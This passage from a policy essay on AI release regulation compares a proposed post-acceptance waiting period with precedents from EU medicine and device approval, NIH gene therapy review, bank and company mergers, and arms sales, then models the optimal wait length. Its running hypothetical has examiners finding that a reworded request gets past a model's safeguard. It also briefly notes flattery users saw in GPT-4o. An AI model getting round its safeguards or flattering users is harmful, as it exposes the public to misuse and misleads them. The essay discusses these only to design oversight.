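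Stages would work as they did at Flamanville only if the regulator published in advance the criteria a model must meet to move to the next stage. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was a first stage of this kind, but it apparently had no published criteria for moving to the next.

The comparison with a reactor fails for deliberate misuse. A reactor is less dangerous at 25% power than at full power, but a model is just as capable for its first user as for its millionth. If 1% of users is a million people, they may well include a skilled attacker. Stages are therefore much better at catching accidents and gradual harms, such as the flattery that users noticed in GPT-4o, than at stopping an attack that needs only one person. To guard against such an attack, examiners have to finish testing the safeguards before the first stage begins. Staged deployment is impossible for a model whose weights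 are published.

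## Medicines, medical devices and gene therapy

Medical regulators often separate the scientific assessment of a product from permission to use it, which gives another institution time for its own review. The European Union does this for new medicines and, in a different order, for some high-risk devices. The United States did it for gene therapy trials from 2000 to 2019. Researchers could not enrol anyone until an advisory committee with no veto had finished reviewing the trial, even if the regulator had already authorised it. That rule is the closest precedent for the imaginary AI statute.

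### From opinion to authorisation

A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU usually applies to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The agency's committee on human medicines has up to 210 days to deliver a scientific opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. Even after a favourable opinion, the company cannot sell the medicine until the European Commission authorises it. The Commission consults a committee of member states and normally decides within 67 days of the opinion, according to EMA (2024).

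To the company, the weeks between the experts' favourable opinion and the Commission's decision are a waiting period. But the experts only advise, and the Commission can still refuse the medicine. The medicine also stays off the market if the Commission misses its deadline.

The Commission nearly always follows the committee, and much of the 67 days is spent on administrative work, such as translating the product information into the EU's languages. For most medicines, nobody re-examines the science in that time, so the interval works like a delayed effective date.

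The EU is about to shorten the Commission's 67-day limit for deciding on a medicine. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reports that negotiators agreed on a new pharmaceutical law in December 2025 and that the compromise text appeared on March 6, 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Pharma Package*, the committee will have 180 days to give its opinion and the Commission 46 days to decide. The combined limit falls from 277 days to 226. EMA expects the new rules to apply from 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, and the current limits remain in force until then.

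### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, slows early Alzheimer's disease by clearing the protein amyloid from the brain, but it can also cause brain swelling and bleeding. EMA's committee recommended refusing it in July 2024, and the companies asked for a re-examination. *EMA committee rethinks stance and recommends Leqembi for Alzheimer's disease* (Philpott, 2024) reported that the committee reversed its position for some patients on November 14. The new opinion covered only people with one or no copy of the gene variant ApoE4 (EMA, 2024). People with two copies face the highest risk of the brain side effects.

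The normal 67 days ran out on January 20, 2025, without a decision. On January 31 the companies announced that the Commission had gone back to the committee with two questions, according to Alzheimer Europe's *European Commission asks the EMA to consider new safety information on lecanemab* (2025). The Commission asked whether safety information that had appeared since November required a change to the opinion, and whether the risk-reduction measures were worded clearly enough for people to apply correctly. BioCentury's *Safety of Alzheimer’s therapy again under scrutiny at EMA’s CHMP* (2025) called the request "an uncommon move".

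The committee replied at the end of February that its opinion needed no update, as Alzheimer Europe's *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission* (2025) reported. The Commission then resumed its work and authorised lecanemab on April 15, 2025.

The second look therefore changed neither which patients could receive lecanemab nor the committee's measures to protect them, but it meant the committee had considered the newer safety reports before the drug went on sale. Nobody could be sure in January that those reports would prove unimportant, so the unchanged outcome does not show that asking the question was a mistake.

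The interval lasted 152 days, 85 more than normal. The committee answered within about four weeks of the companies' announcement, and the Commission then took almost seven weeks to finish, so the legal procedure accounted for more of the extra time than the scientific question did. Lecanemab is only for people in the early stages of the disease, so some patients will have become too ill to qualify while they waited. Their number is hard to estimate, partly because the companies did not start selling the drug in the EU until late August, and some of the delay may have overlapped with preparations they had to make anyway.

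The case also shows a weakness of fixed periods. The companies announced the Commission's request 78 days after the opinion. If the law had let them sell lecanemab automatically after 67 days, they could have launched it before the public learned of the questions. The future 46-day limit would have expired on December 30. An AI regulator could also receive important evidence on day 29, which is another reason to let it suspend its acceptance. The Commission can suspend an authorisation after a medicine goes on sale, but by then patients have been exposed to the risk.

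### Expert panels for high-risk devices

Organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, certify medical devices in Europe. Member states designate these bodies, and a manufacturer pays one for a certificate that allows it to sell its device. The manufacturer chooses which body to use, as an offshore operator chooses its verifier, but a notified body can refuse the certificate.

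Article 54 of Regulation 2017/745 requires a notified body to get a second opinion before it certifies devices in two groups. It must send its assessment of the manufacturer's clinical evidence to an independent expert panel. EMA's *High-risk medical devices* describes the two groups as implants in the highest risk class, such as pacemakers and artificial joints, and powered devices that deliver or remove medicines, such as infusion pumps.

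The panel has 21 days to decide whether to give an opinion. It considers whether the device is new in a way that could have a major effect on patients, and whether devices of that kind have begun to cause more harm. Any opinion is due within 60 days of the panel receiving the file. The notified body can reject the advice but must explain why in writing. If the panel misses its deadline, the notified body may go ahead with certification. The waiting period therefore comes before the certificate is issued, not after.

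Expert panels give opinions on few of the files that notified bodies submit. Donawa's *Four opinions issued by expert panels July22-June23* reports that notified bodies submitted 35 files in the year to June 2023 and the panels gave opinions on four, compared with six opinions the year before. That is about 11% of files, near the bottom of the 10% to 20% that the Commission had expected, according to Medtech Insight's *Expert Panel Review Likely For Just 10% To 20% Of Files Submitted*. The European Commission's list shows that the panel for heart and circulation devices gave five opinions between December 2021 and November 2022 and then none until January 2025.

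These counts do not measure how often panels disagree with notified bodies, because an opinion can support the notified body. Four opinions in a year would also be too few for a reliable rate of disagreement. To find out whether the panels improve decisions, a researcher would have to compare each opinion with the certificate that followed, including any limits on who may receive the device.

The early screening saves time. If all 35 files had waited the full 60 days, the total delay would have been 2,100 days. Because 31 files were released within 21 days and only four were held for 60, the total was no more than 891. An AI statute could copy this by giving examiners a week to decide whether they need the rest of the 30 days, but they would have to decide before testing the model thoroughly.

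Under Article 55, the notified body must tell national authorities about each certificate it grants to a device in these groups, send them the expert opinion, and explain any departure from it. An authority with reasonable concerns can then investigate and restrict the device. The manufacturer doesn't have to wait for this scrutiny before selling, so a device with a faulty certificate can reach patients before an authority acts. Surgeons can't easily remove a faulty pacemaker once it is implanted, which helps explain why the law puts the expert opinion before the certificate.

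In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broad simplification of the device rules, after manufacturers had complained for years that certification was slow and costly. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the proposal can change either article.

### How the gene therapy committee lost its veto

In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). Scientists had just learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. The committee came to include doctors, ethicists and lawyers as well as biologists. When researchers later wanted to put genes into patients, the RAC publicly reviewed the protocol (written plan) for each trial and advised the NIH director whether to approve it.

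The RAC's authority came from NIH's power to withhold funds from institutions that broke its guidelines. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), part of an independent review that NIH commissioned, recounts how an American researcher tried to avoid the committee's authority by carrying out the first human gene transfer experiment in Italy and Israel. NIH later barred him from its funding. Developers could similarly avoid a national waiting period for AI by launching models abroad first, unless the law covered those models.

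By 1995 the RAC had recommended 113 protocols for approval. Because many resembled one another and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the same trials, the RAC stopped reviewing routine protocols that year. In July 1996 the NIH director, Harold Varmus, proposed to abolish the committee and leave approval to the FDA. After public opposition he kept the committee, but in October 1997 he ended its power to approve trials. NIH (1999) explained that it wanted to complement other agencies' work without duplicating it and to preserve public confidence.

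| Period | The committee's role | Could a trial enrol patients before its review? |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 1997 | Recommended approval or refusal, from 1995 only for novel trials | No |
| October 1997 to October 2000 | Advice | Yes |
| October 2000 to April 2016 | Advice | No |
| April 2016 to April 2019 | Advice on exceptional trials | No |
| Since April 2019 | No review of individual trials | Not applicable |

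For the next three years, the RAC could not veto a trial or make researchers wait for its review. A researcher first needed approval from two boards at the hospital or university, one for the protection of people in the trial and one for biological safety. The protocol then went to NIH, which selected about 10% of protocols for public discussion. But the researcher could enrol patients as soon as both boards and the FDA had approved the trial. The FDA had 30 days to decide and sometimes authorised a trial before the RAC had seen it.

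In 2000, Seachrist reported for BioWorld that Ruth Macklin, a bioethicist on the RAC, said the committee had several times reviewed trials that were already treating people. She said its members also never learned whether researchers had followed their recommendations. "We've heard that the investigators we've reviewed take this very seriously," she said, "but without any feedback we don't know."

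### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him a virus carrying a gene meant to treat his inherited liver disorder. He was the first person whose death investigators attributed directly to gene transfer.

The RAC still had its veto when it reviewed the trial in December 1995, and it approved the protocol, so it isn't clear that keeping the veto would have saved him. RAC members later said that the protocol changed when the FDA then reviewed it, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene Therapy Protocol Linked To Death Was Altered At FDA*. By the usual account, the RAC had persuaded the researchers to put the virus into an ordinary vein, and the FDA's review restored their original plan to send it straight to the liver.

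The Institute of Medicine lists other failures that investigators found, including unapproved changes to the trial, gaps in what participants were told, and poor reporting of side effects. A review before the first patient took part could not have caught failures that arose later.

NIH published a proposal for a mandatory wait in August 1999, and the RAC voted for a revised version on September 3, two weeks before Gelsinger died. NIH then postponed the change while it investigated what had gone wrong, so the requirement did not take effect until October 2000.

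### A wait instead of a veto

Varmus asked a working group of scientists, doctors, ethicists and members of the public whether the RAC should get its veto back. In its report, NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), the group said that losing the veto had probably done harm. The RAC had been able to use its approvals to show researchers which kinds of trial were acceptable. Without the veto, many people found serving on the committee less attractive, and researchers could see its advice as unimportant.

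The group also heard a good argument against restoring the veto, that it could duplicate or contradict the safety judgments the FDA and the local boards already made. When the group pressed the RAC's own members, they cared more about discussing trials before anyone enrolled than about approving them. The group unanimously recommended a mandatory wait.

Starting on October 10, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (2000) barred researchers from asking patients to consent to a gene transfer procedure until the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) had completed its review. If the RAC discussed a protocol in public, NIH had to send its recommendations to the researcher and the local boards within 10 working days. The researcher had to answer each recommendation in writing but did not have to follow any of them.

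For a trial the FDA had already authorised, this was a waiting period after regulatory acceptance, imposed by a body with no veto. It had no fixed length or automatic end, because the trial stayed on hold until the review ended. Researchers learned within about 15 days whether the RAC had selected their protocol. If it had, they might wait up to three months for the next quarterly meeting and another two weeks for the letter. They could shorten the delay by sending the protocol to the RAC before the local boards had finished reviewing it, which the old rules had not allowed.

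The RAC could not stop a trial, but its advice had some force because the local biosafety board, which could, had to wait for the RAC to finish before giving final approval. The board also had to consider the RAC's recommendations and the researcher's response. This partly addresses the European Court of Justice's objection in the Cattenom case that advice should come before the decision. The imaginary AI statute has no equivalent of the local board.

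Researchers did not have to send NIH their written response to the RAC's advice until 20 working days after the first patient enrolled. The RAC might therefore learn that a researcher had rejected its advice only after treatment had begun.

### What the reviews found

The best evidence comes from a study by Scharschmidt and Lo, which the Institute of Medicine summarises. They examined 53 public reviews from December 2000 to June 2004, when the wait was in force. RAC members most often questioned the choice of patients, particularly whether a trial should exclude people at greater risk of complications. The next most common concerns were how researchers planned to increase the dose and how they would measure harm.

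These are practical issues that a researcher could fix before enrolling the first patient, and the FDA and local boards had either missed them or not yet dealt with them. The study counted the issues that members raised but did not measure how many injuries their advice prevented. It also did not record how serious the concerns were or how many members shared them. It had no comparison group of trials in other new fields, which matters because experts who read any trial plan closely will probably find something to improve.

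When the RAC reviewed a gene therapy for Parkinson's disease, it recommended that surgeons operate with patients awake rather than under general anaesthesia. The recommendation addressed the dangers of the operation itself, which discussions of gene therapy often overlooked because they concentrated on the gene. An AI examiner might similarly notice that a developer had tested its model thoroughly but paid little attention to the tools the model could use.

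The RAC could also discuss matters that the FDA had to keep confidential. In NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1995), FDA official Philip Noguchi said that after cystic fibrosis patients suffered side effects from a virus, the FDA could readily persuade other researchers to adjust their doses because the side effects were public. Without that publicity, the FDA would have had to put trials on hold until someone resolved the problem. Publicity gave the FDA no new legal power, but the researchers also knew that the FDA could stop their trials.

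The public system depended on researchers reporting honestly. After Gelsinger's death, NIH asked roughly 70 researchers who used the same or a similar method for their safety data. Many researchers and companies had not reported serious side effects to NIH when they occurred, or had marked the reports confidential. NIH and the FDA later adopted common reporting rules and a shared database. Under the 2000 rule, researchers were also to leave trade secrets out of their submissions so that the RAC could discuss everything in public. AI developers could likewise write a public version of the safety case that leaves out trade secrets.

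### Why the review ended

As experience with gene therapy grew, the RAC selected fewer trials for public review. It reviewed every protocol in 1992, 37% in 2002 and 20% in 2012. Critics complained that these reviews added time and expense, and by then the FDA had its own specialist office.

The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Oversight of Emerging Clinical Research* (2014) praised the RAC's past work but found that reviewing individual protocols "no longer offers unique benefits except in special circumstances". It recommended public review only if other bodies could not assess a trial adequately and the trial also met at least one of three criteria: it used a gene, carrier or delivery method for the first time in people, its safety data came from a new and unproven kind of laboratory test, or the treatment had possible toxic effects that were not widely known.

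The Institute applied these criteria to three trials that the RAC had recently selected. The RAC would still have reviewed a treatment for children with a rare nerve disease, because nobody had tried the gene or the route of delivery. A brain cancer trial might have qualified, since the risks of injecting its virus into the bloodstream were unclear. A trial for head and neck cancer would not have qualified, even though it was the first American trial of the treatment, because researchers had already tested all its components.

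The Institute also objected that the RAC was "self-perpetuating" because it chose which protocols to review. NIH (2016) adopted the recommendations, and from April 27 that year researchers had to submit the local boards' written views on whether a RAC review was warranted, according to NIH's *RAC Revisions Factsheet* (2016). Few public reviews followed. A later commenter to NIH suggested that the RAC's members might have reviewed more trials if given the chance. The low number does not prove that few trials needed review, because a local board that asked for one would have been admitting that it needed help and delaying its own institution's trial.

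In April 2019, NIH ended the reviews altogether. NIH (2019) said it did so because the FDA had now licensed gene therapies, oversight had kept pace with the science, and researchers were reporting the same information twice. Most of the 43 comments it had received supported some parts of the plan and criticised others. Some people warned that gene editing raised new questions and that no other body examined trials in public. Others said local boards lacked the expertise to manage without the RAC.

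NIH replied that there was "not sufficient evidence to justify the unique oversight" of gene therapy. It also argued that local boards had always been responsible for biological safety, and that saying they needed the RAC undermined their authority. The second argument is weak, because a board can have a duty without the expertise to carry it out. NIH kept the RAC under a new name to discuss emerging biotechnology in general. It also stopped updating the public database of trials, so local boards lost a record of past problems as well as the RAC's advice.

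Gene therapy had become more familiar by then, and the FDA had caught up with the RAC's expertise. An AI regulator may find it harder to catch up, because each new frontier model can do things that earlier models could not. For years, most frontier models might count as first of their kind under a criterion like the Institute's. The examiners would have to review nearly all of them, as the RAC did in 1992, but with far less time for each.

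NIH could also easily dismiss the evidence because the main study had counted concerns rather than results. An AI statute could require the examining bodies to record each recommendation, whether the developer adopted it before release, and whether the problem it addressed later appeared in use. After a few years, legislators could use those records to decide whether to shorten the wait, limit it to exceptional models or end it.

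## Waiting periods in which another authority can act

Examiners who lacked a veto over an AI model's deployment would have time and a right to be heard. For bank mergers, company mergers and arms sales, American law also gives another authority the power to stop the transaction during the waiting period. That power is easy to use in some cases and almost impossible in others, so comparing them helps separate its effect from the effect of the waiting time.

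| Transaction | What starts the wait | Usual length | Who can act | What it takes to stop the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank merger | A banking regulator's approval | 30 days, or as few as 15 | Justice Department | A lawsuit, which normally suspends the approval at once |
| Large company merger | The companies' own filings | 30 days, or longer if officials ask for more documents | Federal Trade Commission or Justice Department | A court order, unless the companies give way |
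| Arms sale | The president's formal notice | 30 days, or 15 for close allies | Congress | A law, which the president can veto |

### Bank mergers

Two American banks that want to merge need approval from a federal banking regulator. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations governing insured depository institutions*, the regulator must normally first ask the attorney general for a report on how the merger would affect competition. The attorney general has 30 days to provide it. The regulator may approve the merger even if the report is unfavourable.

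After the approval, the banks must normally wait 30 days before they merge. The regulator can shorten the wait to as little as 15 days if the attorney general agrees and has made no adverse comment. The wait is five days in an emergency, and there is none if the regulator has to act immediately to keep a bank from failing. The U.S. Code sets the same 30-, 15- and five-day waits for acquisitions by companies that own banks.

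This closely matches the imaginary AI statute in form. It also answers the European Court of Justice's objection in the Cattenom case, because the Justice Department gives its advice before the decision and keeps the right to act afterwards.

During the wait, the Justice Department can sue to stop the merger under the antitrust laws. The suit suspends the regulator's approval unless the court orders otherwise, and the judge considers the competition question afresh. The department can therefore delay a merger on its own, but a neutral judge settles the dispute.

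If nobody sues in time, the banks can merge, and nobody can later challenge the merger itself under the antitrust laws except by claiming monopolisation. The banks get some certainty in return for waiting. An AI developer would like the same protection, but new evidence about a model keeps emerging after its release, so a legislature could safely protect the developer only against objections based on what officials already knew.

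The Justice Department could sue over bank mergers before the thirty-day waiting period existed. A 1960 law required banking regulators to ask for its opinion, which they could disregard. In 1961 the Comptroller of the Currency, who regulates national banks, approved a merger of the second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia despite unfavourable reports from the department and the Federal Reserve. The department sued a day later and won in the Supreme Court in 1963, as Jonathan Kanter recalled while he was its antitrust chief, in *Assistant Attorney General Jonathan Kanter Delivers Keynote Address at Brookings Institution*.

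Banks could not tell when such a suit might come. Time's *Confusion in Justice* describes how the department sued three days before a large Chicago merger that the Treasury had already approved. The department had earlier led the banks to believe it would wait until they had merged. The thirty-day limit, which Congress set in 1966, guaranteed the department time to sue before the banks combined and set a date after which the banks no longer had to worry about such a suit.

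Suits over bank mergers are now rare. The Justice Department received 4,354 bank merger applications in fiscal years 2015 to 2024, according to its *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics*, and filed 87 merger complaints across all industries. The figures do not show how many of the complaints concerned banks, but even if all of them did, the department would have sued over only 2% of the applications. The true share is almost certainly far lower. In the last two of those years, the department received 480 bank merger applications and filed one merger complaint across all industries.

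Although most of these mergers may have been harmless, there is also direct evidence that banks changed their plans to avoid a suit. Kanter said in 2023 that the department had for many years made agreements with merging banks to remedy its concerns (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). A bank might agree to sell some branches to a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Growing Bank Antitrust Scrutiny Threatens Effort to Ease Mergers* describes these sales as concessions banks made for merger approval.

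Kanter wanted to stop negotiating such agreements and send the regulators fuller reports instead, partly because selling branches did not always solve the problem. Keith Noreika, a former acting comptroller, complained that conflicting signals would discourage banks from merging. A bank can expect no challenge during the thirty-day waiting period if it has settled with the department, but not if it knows only that the department has written a critical report.

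The department's power therefore has much of its effect before the waiting period begins. If AI examiners could suspend an acceptance, developers would probably ask them what they wanted long before day 0. The public might never hear about the resulting bargains. It would also be harder to tell whether these bargains worked than it is with banks, because a regulator can count the branches a bank has sold but has no equally simple way to measure whether a safeguard has improved.

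### Merger notification

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies in any industry to notify the government before a large merger. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department share merger enforcement. Their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* explains that, before the Act, companies often completed doubtful mergers before officials could study them, and courts were then reluctant to break up the merged firms.

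The companies file with both agencies and usually wait 30 days. No regulator has approved anything at that point, so this is a review period with default release. If either agency wants more information, it issues a "second request" for documents and data. The companies must then wait until both companies have substantially complied, and normally for another 30 days after that. To delay the merger further without the companies' consent, the agency has to go to court.

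The figures for the year to September 2025 show how few mergers reach the later stages.

| Stage | Mergers | Share of those eligible for a second request |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reported the merger | 2,006 | Not applicable |
| Agencies had the power to issue a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| An agency opened an initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| An agency issued a second request | 41 | 2.1% |
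| An agency took enforcement action | 16 | 0.8% |

Some of the enforcement actions will have concerned mergers that companies reported a year earlier, so the last row is only a rough guide. The share of second requests was 3% the year before, according to American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are Almost Back*. About nine in ten mergers went through without even an initial investigation. The agencies looked hardest at the biggest deals, investigating ten of the 19 worth more than $10 billion and issuing second requests in four. They issued none for the 195 deals worth between $200 million and $300 million.

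The agencies took action against 18 mergers, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act. They started litigation over five, and in the other 13 the companies abandoned the merger, changed it or agreed to a settlement. The year before, 26 of 32 actions ended with the companies dropping or restructuring the deal without a suit, according to the FTC's *FY24 HSR Annual Report*.

Even a suit that fails can change the outcome. In March 2025 the FTC sued to stop GTCR, an investment firm that owned the medical-device coatings maker Biocoat, from buying Biocoat's main rival, Surmodics. The court ruled against the FTC, but the companies sold part of Biocoat's coatings business anyway. The FTC credits its complaint for the sale. It has an interest in saying so, but the companies had little other reason to sell.

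The agencies can also end the wait early. In fiscal year 2016 they granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests to do so, or 80%. They suspended the practice in February 2021, and in fiscal year 2023 they granted none of 780 requests. By 2025 the rate had recovered to only 29%. Congress did not change the legal waiting period in those years, but most companies ended up waiting much longer.

How quickly the agencies can sort mergers depends on what the first filing contains. They introduced a more demanding form in February 2025 because they thought the previous one, which was nearly fifty years old, gave them too little information about modern mergers. A federal court struck down the new form a year later, and the FTC has appealed. Companies must also file honestly. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR, alleging that it had altered some documents in its filings and withheld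 others.

Merging companies sometimes start combining before the waiting period ends. Two oil companies and the business one of them was buying agreed to pay $5.6 million after the buyer's side took over important parts of the seller's daily operations too soon. An AI developer could similarly break a standstill by letting a favoured customer use the model before day 30. The maximum fine for breaking the merger rules is $53,088 a day, which would be a small expense for a frontier developer.

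Examiners could sort AI models the way the merger agencies sort deals, but sorting would save them less work. The agencies receive about 2,000 reports a year, most of them about ordinary transactions. A country might have twenty or thirty frontier releases a year, and a much larger share would deserve a close look. Sorting would help mainly with minor updates.

### Arms sales

The president must formally notify Congress before the government concludes a large arms sale to another country. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) puts the usual notice at 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and five other allies. Congress can stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval, though it has never done so. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

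Blocking an arms sale used to be easier for Congress, at least in law. From 1974, simple majorities in both chambers could do it without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress could not give its votes legal force in this way, and in 1986 Congress changed the arms law to match. The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2022) counts 172 resolutions of the old type and 102 joint resolutions up to May 2022. None of the old type passed both chambers, so the veto cannot be the only reason Congress has not blocked sales. Many members were probably reluctant to embarrass an ally or their own president once he had announced a sale.

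One joint resolution, on a 1985 sale to Jordan, did become law and led President Reagan to postpone the sale. The next year, large majorities in both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the most controversial item, the portable Stinger missile, from the package. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding the veto, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

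Opposition has altered other sales too. In 1981 Reagan made written commitments about a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia to win a close Senate vote, and Congress later required him to certify before delivery that the commitments had been met. In 2016, after members of Congress objected to subsidising eight F-16 fighters for Pakistan, the US government told Pakistan to pay for them with its own money, and Pakistan let the offer expire.

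More recent votes have had less effect. TRT World's *US Senate rejects Saudi arms sales in rebuke to Trump* reported that the Senate voted 53 to 45 against sales to Gulf countries in 2019, well short of the 67 votes it would need to override a veto. Both chambers passed three of the resolutions to block the sales, Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override him. In April 2026 the Senate voted 59 to 40 and 63 to 36 against taking up resolutions to block sales of bulldozers and bombs to Israel, according to Newsmax's *Many Senate Dems Join GOP Backing of Israel Military Sales* (2026). The resolutions won more support than similar ones had the previous July, but not enough to stop the sales.

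Congress has had more practical influence through an informal step before the official notice. Since 2012 the State Department has told the foreign affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before formally notifying Congress. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* explains that the department traditionally held back the formal notice if the chair or the senior opposition member of either committee objected. This allowed one legislator to delay a sale that both chambers together could not stop. It also allowed Congress and the administration to negotiate in private before the president publicly committed to the sale.

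No law requires the government to respect these holds. In 2025 the Trump administration overrode one on weapons for Israel and another on weapons for the United Arab Emirates. The president can also skip the formal waiting period by declaring an emergency. Administrations of both parties did so in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the government did so again in March 2026 for sales to four Middle Eastern countries. The president must give Congress a detailed justification, but nobody else has to agree that there is an emergency.

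*Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti, 2026) proposes reversing the default, so that an arms sale would need a joint resolution of approval. Congress could then stop a sale by doing nothing. The equivalent for AI would be a legislative vote on every frontier model, which would be far too slow and would probably depend more on politics than on test results.

The Justice Department and Congress both seldom use their formal powers to stop anything, yet banks sell branches to satisfy the department, while presidents have overridden congressional holds. This is probably because the department can sue on its own, whereas Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers. The comparison is imperfect, since presidents have more freedom in foreign policy than banks have in business. But it suggests that a legislature should pay more attention to how many people must agree to use a power than to how drastic the power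 is.

### A power to reopen the acceptance

In the imaginary release, examiners report on day 20 that a reworded request gets past a safeguard. If the waiting period is the only rule, the developer can launch on day 30 without fixing the flaw.

Now suppose the regulator can suspend its acceptance for 14 days when new evidence raises a serious doubt. If it reads the report and suspends on day 22, the developer cannot launch before day 36. A repair that takes eighteen days, the length of time Anthropic's models were under export controls in June 2026, will be ready on day 38. Most developers would wait the extra two days, but if one insists on launching on day 36, the regulator can withdraw its acceptance altogether.

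An official who disliked a company could use the same power to reopen a question the regulator had already settled. A competitor could hold back its evidence until day 29. The statute should therefore allow only one suspension for each finding and let the developer appeal quickly to a court. It should also define new evidence carefully. If the regulator knew about a weakness but thought it trivial, proof that it is serious should count as new.

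It is harder to deal with a regulator that refuses to reopen its decision because it does not want to admit a mistake. Bank merger law avoids this problem by letting a different institution suspend the approval and ask a judge to decide. An AI statute could borrow part of that rule by letting the examiners ask a court for a short suspension. The acceptance would stand until the judge agreed, so the examiners would still have no veto.

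The arms sales record is a reason to make temporary suspensions easy to impose. If a suspension needed a full commission vote and a minister's consent, the regulator would rarely manage one in ten days. A single senior official should be able to impose a two-week suspension, while a permanent withdrawal should need a fuller procedure.

### A published reply to each serious finding

A duty to reply adds little time. The regulator and the developer might have seven days to publish an answer to each serious finding. Each would have to say whether it accepted the facts, what would change before release, and why any remaining risk was tolerable.

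In the hypothetical case, the replies are published on day 27. The developer might promise a repair and postpone the launch, mainly because its customers can now read about the flaw. Or the regulator might write that models already on sale give attackers the same help. Other laboratories can check that claim, and if it is true, the launch on day 30 does little harm. But if the regulator has no power to reopen its decision, an admission of the flaw will be useful mostly to a court after an accident.

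The merger agencies rarely explain their decisions when they do not have to. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found only two closing statements among the outcomes the agencies announced in 2025, though they had been issuing an average of more than 52 second requests a year. Banking regulators, by contrast, must report every approved merger to Congress with their reasons and a summary of any report from the attorney general. However, they do this once a year, usually long after the banks have merged.

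The regulator's replies can easily become boilerplate, stating only that it "carefully considered" each finding. Examiners could also abuse the rule by calling many small faults serious, leaving the regulator no time to answer the one that matters. A common severity scale would help with both problems, because examiners would have to justify a high score and the regulator would have to explain giving a lower one.

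### Early release when examiners have no objection

If the examiners are satisfied by day 15, waiting another fifteen days achieves nothing. Bank merger law is a sensible model because it sets a minimum wait that nobody can shorten in an ordinary case, and beyond that minimum the wait can end early only if the institution that might object explicitly agrees.

In the imaginary case, the release date depends on whether the rule requires consent from one examining body or both. One body finishes on day 14 and finds nothing significant, while the other is still testing. If one body's consent is enough, the public gets the model on day 15, five days before the second body finds the way around the safeguard. If both must agree in writing, the model is still on hold when the second body reports the problem. Silence should never count as consent, because a body that was too busy to begin testing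 would then be treated as having approved the release.

The main danger of early release is that it gives examiners something to bargain with. They might withhold consent until the developer made changes unrelated to safety or promised them better access next time. Developers and politicians would also press them to consent quickly to the release of a popular model. The statute could require each examining body to publish its consent and a list of the tests it had completed. Researchers could later check whether models released early caused more problems than the others.

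The merger agencies' four-year suspension of early termination points to the opposite risk. If examiners can refuse to end a wait early and need not give a reason, they can turn every fifteen-day wait back into a thirty-day one. A cautious office would have good reason to do this, because people will blame it for releasing a bad model early and will rarely notice when it delays a good one.

### Extension only on stated grounds

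Ten days may be too few to find out how serious a flaw is. Suppose the examiners may ask for one extension of up to fifteen days if they name the doubtful claim in the safety case, the test that would settle it and how long the test would take. On day 26 they ask for all fifteen days to find out whether the reworded request also works in long hacking tasks. The regulator agrees, and the earliest launch date moves from day 30 to day 45.

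The developer need not lose all of that time if the statute also allows early release. If the examiners establish by day 33 that older models give the same help, they can withdraw their objection, and the developer can launch on day 34. If the flaw is real and the repair is ready on day 38, the examiners can test it for three days and release the model on day 42.

Merger law has a good way to discourage stalling. The extra 30 days after a second request do not begin until the companies have substantially complied, so companies that answer slowly delay their own merger. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, could reward developers for answering slowly. But officials can also use the merger rule to cause delay, by requesting so many documents that the companies need months to comply. An AI developer's model might be out of date by then. The statute should limit requests to the claim named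 in the extension and set a final date.

Somebody other than the examiners also has to check the grounds for an extension. The president must state reasons when using the emergency power over arms sales, but no one can reject a poor reason, which is partly why administrations have used the power more and more often. If the examiners could approve their own extensions, they would soon routinely claim that further testing was needed. The regulator could check the grounds, but it might refuse too readily when an extension threatened its own decision, so the examiners would need a quick way to appeal.

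An extension also does little without a power to reopen, because the developer could still launch the same faulty model on day 45, regardless of what the examiners had proved by then.

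## What a day of waiting costs and what it must achieve

Suspensions and extensions can lengthen a thirty-day wait to forty-five days. A legislature choosing the length must compare the harm another day of examination is likely to prevent with what is lost by going another day without the model. A short formula makes the comparison explicit, although most of its inputs are guesses.

### A formula for the length of the wait

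The expected net value of a wait of T days is:

p·a·H·(1 − e^(−λT)) − c·T

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the accepted model has a serious flaw the regulator missed | 5% |
| a | Chance that finding the flaw changes the release | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| H | Harm from the flaw that withdrawing the model after release would not prevent | $20 billion |
| λ | Examiners' daily detection rate | 0.05 |
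| c | Daily cost of the wait, less what defenders gain from it | $10 million |

The part in brackets is the chance that examiners find an existing flaw within T days. At a rate of 0.05 a day, they have an even chance of finding it by day 14 and a 78% chance by day 30. Multiplying this chance by p, a and H gives the expected harm the wait prevents.

The cost rises by the same amount every day, but each day of testing prevents less than the day before, because examiners have probably already found whatever they were going to find. Day T prevents about λ·p·a·H·e^(−λT) of expected harm. The wait should end when that amount has fallen to c, which gives the best length:

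T* = (1/λ)·ln(λpaH/c)

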